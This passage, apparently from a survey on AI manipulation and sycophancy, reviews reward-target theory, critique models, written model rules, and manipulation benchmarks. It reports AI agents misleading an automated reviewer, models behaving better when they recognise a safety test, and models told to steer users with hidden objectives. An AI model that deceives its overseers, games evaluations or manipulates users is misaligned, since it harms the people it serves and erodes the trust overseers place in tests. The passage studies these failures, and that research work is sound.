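In their main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. If the recommender is rewarded with the ratings Bob gives at the time, three videos score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the recommender does best by converting him. Before the change, Bob would want it never to show him such videos, but afterwards he would want it always to show them. The mathematics can't determine which preference is right. If the videos were about exercise, many people would side with the later Bob, though the ratings could be the same.

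Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for training.

| Target | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off after three videos |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system holds people to their old views, including unhealthy ones |
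| Natural shifts | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's right now, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
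| Privileged reward | That of whichever version of the person the developer trusts most | The developer has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
| Unambiguous benefit | That of every version the person could become | Again, often the system may do nothing |

Most of the methods described so far appear here in some form. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives and their own earlier penalty close to natural shifts. They liken ordinary RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness when the advice changes the person's values as well as their circumstances.

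A system that optimises only for a person's initial judgement can still change that person, even though it gains nothing by making later preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. He then comes to hate it, but the system will keep pushing because he would originally have wanted it to.

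Short horizons don't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait raises clicks today but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon will favour it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The last target in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as having no system, so that

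$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{do nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$. Training then looks for a policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for one version without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, but a single version of a person who objects can veto almost anything.

These tiny, invented examples prove that each target can fail, but not that it often would. Deciding whose judgement should count is fairly easy in the case of the shop assistant that lied about 5G, because hardly anyone would object to using the judgement of a customer who knows the facts. It is much harder for companion apps, therapy and politics, where a conversation can change what someone cares about. Even there, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other in acceptable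 ways without having solved this problem.

### The tutor

Carroll and colleagues mention teaching as a case where the system's whole purpose is to influence people. For example, an AI tutor might have a pupil who thinks she is hopeless at algebra and wants the tutor to do her homework.

If an AI tutor is rewarded for the approval of a student who hates algebra, its behaviour depends on which of her judgements count. If her initial judgement counts, the tutor does her homework all year. If her judgement at each moment counts, it may do better by telling her that she has already mastered the subject. Her final judgement would reward teaching that left her loving algebra, but it would equally reward flattery that wrongly convinced her she was good at it. A ban on influence would stop the tutor from teaching at all, because any lesson that works changes what she believes. A path-specific objective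 that held her beliefs about algebra fixed would not reward the tutor for helping her understand it. Requiring the tutor to benefit her by her own judgement at every stage might allow some teaching, as long as she would be glad to pass the exam even while she hated algebra.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. For education, it suggests comparing the system's effects with those of a human tutor instead of with no intervention. This is the more sensible comparison because it allows ordinary teaching but would flag an AI tutor whose pupils became unusually devoted to it. However, it assumes that human tutors' influence on their pupils is acceptable, and it might also penalise an AI tutor for getting pupils more interested in algebra than most human tutors could.

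In algebra the developer has an easier option, which is to reward the tutor for the pupil's marks in an exam a month later. The tutor could still drill her in exam tricks, but it could no longer earn the reward just by convincing her that she understood. An exam can't settle what a pupil should conclude about abortion or the existence of God, so for those lessons somebody still has to decide which ways of changing her mind are fair.

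## Better judging, explicit rules and tests for manipulation

Developers who can't build fair influence into the objective can keep approval as the reward and make it harder to gain approval dishonestly. They can give judges more help, give the model written rules about influence, and test for manipulation before release.

### Helping raters find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to critique summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Raters who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working without them. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had made deliberately misleading. But the models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

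*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs, so the researchers knew of at least one real mistake that a good critique should mention. The trained critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also made some up. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

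Neither critic was rewarded for getting the work rejected, so they had less incentive to bluff than Bob did in DeepMind's debates. However, McAleese and colleagues trained their critic partly on people's preferences between critiques. This recreates the original problem in the critic, since a critique can also win approval by sounding damaging.

Critiques work best when the rater would have marked the answer down if they had noticed the flaw. For example, a critic with a second camera could have told the robot hand's raters that the hand wasn't holding the ball, though a critic using the same camera as the raters would have made the same mistake. Critiques may help much less when raters see the flaw and don't mind it, as is presumably true of some people when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel.

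Giving raters more time has a similar limit. It should help them catch factual errors they would miss in a hurry, but the students who judged Wen and colleagues' programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and still made more mistakes. Experts can correct errors that come from ignorance, if the developer can afford to hire them, but they may still prefer a confident answer. A jury of experts removes only the errors that its members don't share.

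### Penalising approval for wrong answers

Developers can also recheck a sample of approved answers and penalise the model when one turns out to be wrong. The illustration of the failed task shows how large the penalty has to be. Hiding the failure earned 0.9 when nobody noticed, and admitting it earned 0.2. Suppose ordinary raters never notice, but experts recheck a share $q$ of the answers and recognise a hidden failure with probability $d$. If the model loses $L$ points when they do, hiding stops paying once

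$$L > \frac{0.7}{qd} - 0.9$$

If experts recheck 5% of answers and never miss a hidden failure, a penalty of just over 13 points is enough. If they miss half of the hidden failures, the penalty must be 27 points. If they miss all of them because they share the raters' blind spot, no penalty is large enough.

Raising the penalty can't make up for poor checking, because the penalty also applies to good work that the experts wrongly reject. Suppose they wrongly reject half of the unusual but correct answers they recheck. With the 27-point penalty, such an answer would earn about 0.2 on average, no more than an admission of failure would, so the model would learn to avoid unusual answers, including correct ones.

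An answer key avoids this problem. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) rewarded a "helpful" model for maths solutions that were both correct and convincing to a smaller model. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the smaller model could practise catching them. During training, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful version's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky version's. Rewarding persuasiveness therefore helped people judge solutions when the reward also required correctness, but the method needs questions with known answers.

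### Putting the rules in writing

A rule can forbid something that raters enjoy. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model on a short list of written principles in two stages:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. Training then teaches the model to produce the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning.

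People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness, while the principles governed harmlessness. A developer could add a principle against flattery, and it would count against a flattering answer however much users liked it. But the AI judge has to recognise flattery, and the wording of the principles matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics built on values like empathy and supportiveness made a model agree inappropriately more often.

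Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and not to foster reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection.

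OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through selective emphasis. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Both documents deal sensibly with the earlier plane-crash case, in which entirely true statements create a false overall impression.

Training may not enforce a published rule. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update that flattered users. When a written rule conflicts with what thumbs-up clicks reward, the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each has in training.

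### How much training can reduce these failures

The broadest recent evidence comes from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

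Each method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 60% and a perfect score is 100%, reaching 70% is a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the tests so that a method got no credit unless results improved on every test.

| Failure | What the tests penalised | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
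| Deception | Saying something the model privately "knows" is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Sycophancy improved the least of all ten failures. Nearly every method for reducing it trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Even so, the result beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, which closed about 12% of the gap. However, the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

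The figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts on average and some of those best attempts will have been lucky. But for all ten failures, the leading methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains mostly held up in simulated conversations and on larger models. Improvements made by working on a single test didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues also had a Claude model train an early version of Opus 4.8, a much more capable system. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on a combined audit of all ten failures, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The Claude model needed only about 2,400 training examples, so fixing a measurable failure may take fairly little training.

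The researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning. This matters a lot because a developer might fix a model's sycophancy and then train it on user feedback that rewards sycophancy. The tests also cover only a narrow form of sycophancy, giving in to a stated belief, so they wouldn't catch a chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to stay up talking. The paper's current title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" and describes the result better.

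An automated reviewer had to approve each method, and in 8 of 1,601 cases an agent tried to win approval by misleading it. One agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test and defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". None of these attempts ranked near the top.

### Benchmarks for manipulation

Sycophancy tests can usually compare a model's answer with a correct one. Testing for manipulation is harder because it requires judging how a model influenced someone. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 invented situations, divided equally among emotional support, shopping, life planning, public issues and decisions where the rules are unclear.

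Each model received a hidden objective, a description of the user's weaknesses and an instruction never to mention the objective. It wrote private reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also served as the judge, reading both the replies and the reasoning. The judge scored 15 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10.

Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored significantly lower, so capability alone doesn't determine how manipulative a model is. No model flatly denied facts the user had stated or stubbornly defended an error the user had pointed out. The models relied more on flattery and hiding their aims.

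Some of this follows from the instructions. The researchers told the models to hide their objective, and the judge gave them points for hiding it. They also told the judge to be strict and to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model had planned it. When 14 people scored a sample of the conversations, their scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.46. The people also disagreed widely with each other, which suggests that the concept is hard for anyone to score.

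The benchmark also measured how well the simulated users kept their independence. Fabricated facts, fake authority and false concessions were rare, but each point scored on them was associated with a larger drop in resistance than a point on any other tactic. This is weak evidence about real people because the same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, and the simulated users had instructions to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the chatbot exploited a weakness.

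The most useful result for developers came from changing the objective. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy and give complete information, its score for fostering dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0. When they put extra pressure on it to steer the user, both scores rose. Neither change had much effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. A good instruction can therefore help, at least with some models, but a company can easily replace it with one that encourages manipulation.

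CogManip gave every model a hidden objective, so it mostly measures how models behave when asked to steer people. It doesn't show whether training on approval taught them to do so. Running the benchmark without the hidden objective on one model before and after such training would test this more directly.

In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, more than 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much it changed what people believed and did. A model that used more of the tactics wasn't reliably more successful, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects.

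### When manipulation becomes a reason not to release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company must then review the case for the model's safety before releasing it to the public.

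This sets a high bar and mainly concerns what people could do with a model. A chatbot that learned to encourage a few vulnerable users would probably fall well below that bar, because nobody is misusing the chatbot and it may be only ordinarily persuasive to the average person. A company would need a separate rule for that, such as OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let behaviour problems block a launch.

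### Warning users during the conversation

If training and testing fail to catch manipulation, warnings in the interface might still protect the user. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, some users saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each suspicious reply, and users could click to see which phrase was the problem and what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. People who had these warnings moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's harmful objective, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

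The warned group also thought the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased. They were less willing to act on the advice, but this effect was smaller. People challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of messages and put up no resistance in about 40%. Going along with the chatbot was associated with larger shifts in belief, though people who were already persuaded may have had less to object to.

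The warnings were accurate because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. A real product would have to detect manipulation from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model and gave up. Agreement between the model's labels and those of two researchers was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

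Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure how false alarms would affect trust in honest advice. Warnings don't change the training reward unless the people who supply the ratings see them too. Warned users judged the chatbot more harshly, so their ratings might discourage manipulation if used in training. But that training would also reward manipulative tactics that the detector misses.

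### Users whom the tests leave out

Williams and colleagues' models behaved well with most simulated users and badly with a few, yet they scored well on standard tests. One reason is that a test can miss those few users by chance. If 2% of users trigger the harmful behaviour, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. If only one user in a thousand does, a test with 200 users will miss them all about 82% of the time.

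Testers are more likely to catch manipulation if they deliberately include vulnerable people, as CogManip does by giving every simulated user a weakness. But they have to guess which weaknesses matter. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model targeted people who liked the colour red, which few testers would think to check. Comparing a model's behaviour across many pairs of users who differ in one detail would be more promising, though expensive.

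### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that American models were more aware of tests at first, but Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the same level within a few months.

Noticing a test is harmless if the model acts the same way regardless, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution. But Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that the model often acts differently when it notices a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic published little on whether these choices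 made the model look better or worse, so it's hard to know how to correct for them.

A model's beliefs about a safety test can raise or lower its score. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was widest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, and misinforming it about the test's purpose lowered its score.

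That may explain a result that at first seems to conflict with theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". That line revealed both that this was a test and what it was testing. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

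None of these studies measured manipulation, but manipulation tests look especially easy to recognise, because few real conversations include a prompt that gives the model a hidden objective and a list of the user's weaknesses. A low score could therefore mean either that the model is honest or that it recognised the purpose of the test. This is less of a concern for a model with a fixed misleading habit, like Wen and colleagues' programmer, because it can't switch to different behaviour when tested. Tests are least trustworthy for models that keep track of who is judging them, which are also the models most able to manipulate. Developers can also monitor a model in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, but the pre-release testing described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggests that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

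### Which premise each method addresses

The methods from this and the preceding sections act on different steps of the argument.

| Method | Premise it weakens | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keys, and penalties for approved answers that prove wrong | 1: the score reflects judgement, not truth | Questions with no known answer, and errors that the checkers share |
| Critiques, more time, experts and debate | 2: the system can raise its score by changing beliefs | Flaws that nobody points out or that the judge doesn't mind |
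| Ratings given after the outcome | 2 | Harm that shows up late, and advice that changes what the person values |
| Short horizons and objectives that leave out beliefs | 3: training reinforces the behaviour | Flattery that pays off at once, and influence as a side effect |
| Written rules and alignment training | 3 | Breaches that the AI judge can't recognise, and later training that rewards them |
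| Manipulation benchmarks | None directly, but they help to measure 4 and 5 | Rare users, and models that recognise the test |
| Warnings to users | 2, if raters see them too | Tactics that the detector misses |

No method makes premise 4 false, because whether an influence counts as manipulation is a matter of definition. Premise 5 depends on what remains when developers combine the methods, and that depends on whether the methods fail in the same places. If a critic and an expert each miss 20% of misleading answers, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same answers. Many of these methods rely on a person or model recognising a misleading answer, so their misses probably overlap and let through more misleading answers than the number of safeguards would suggest.
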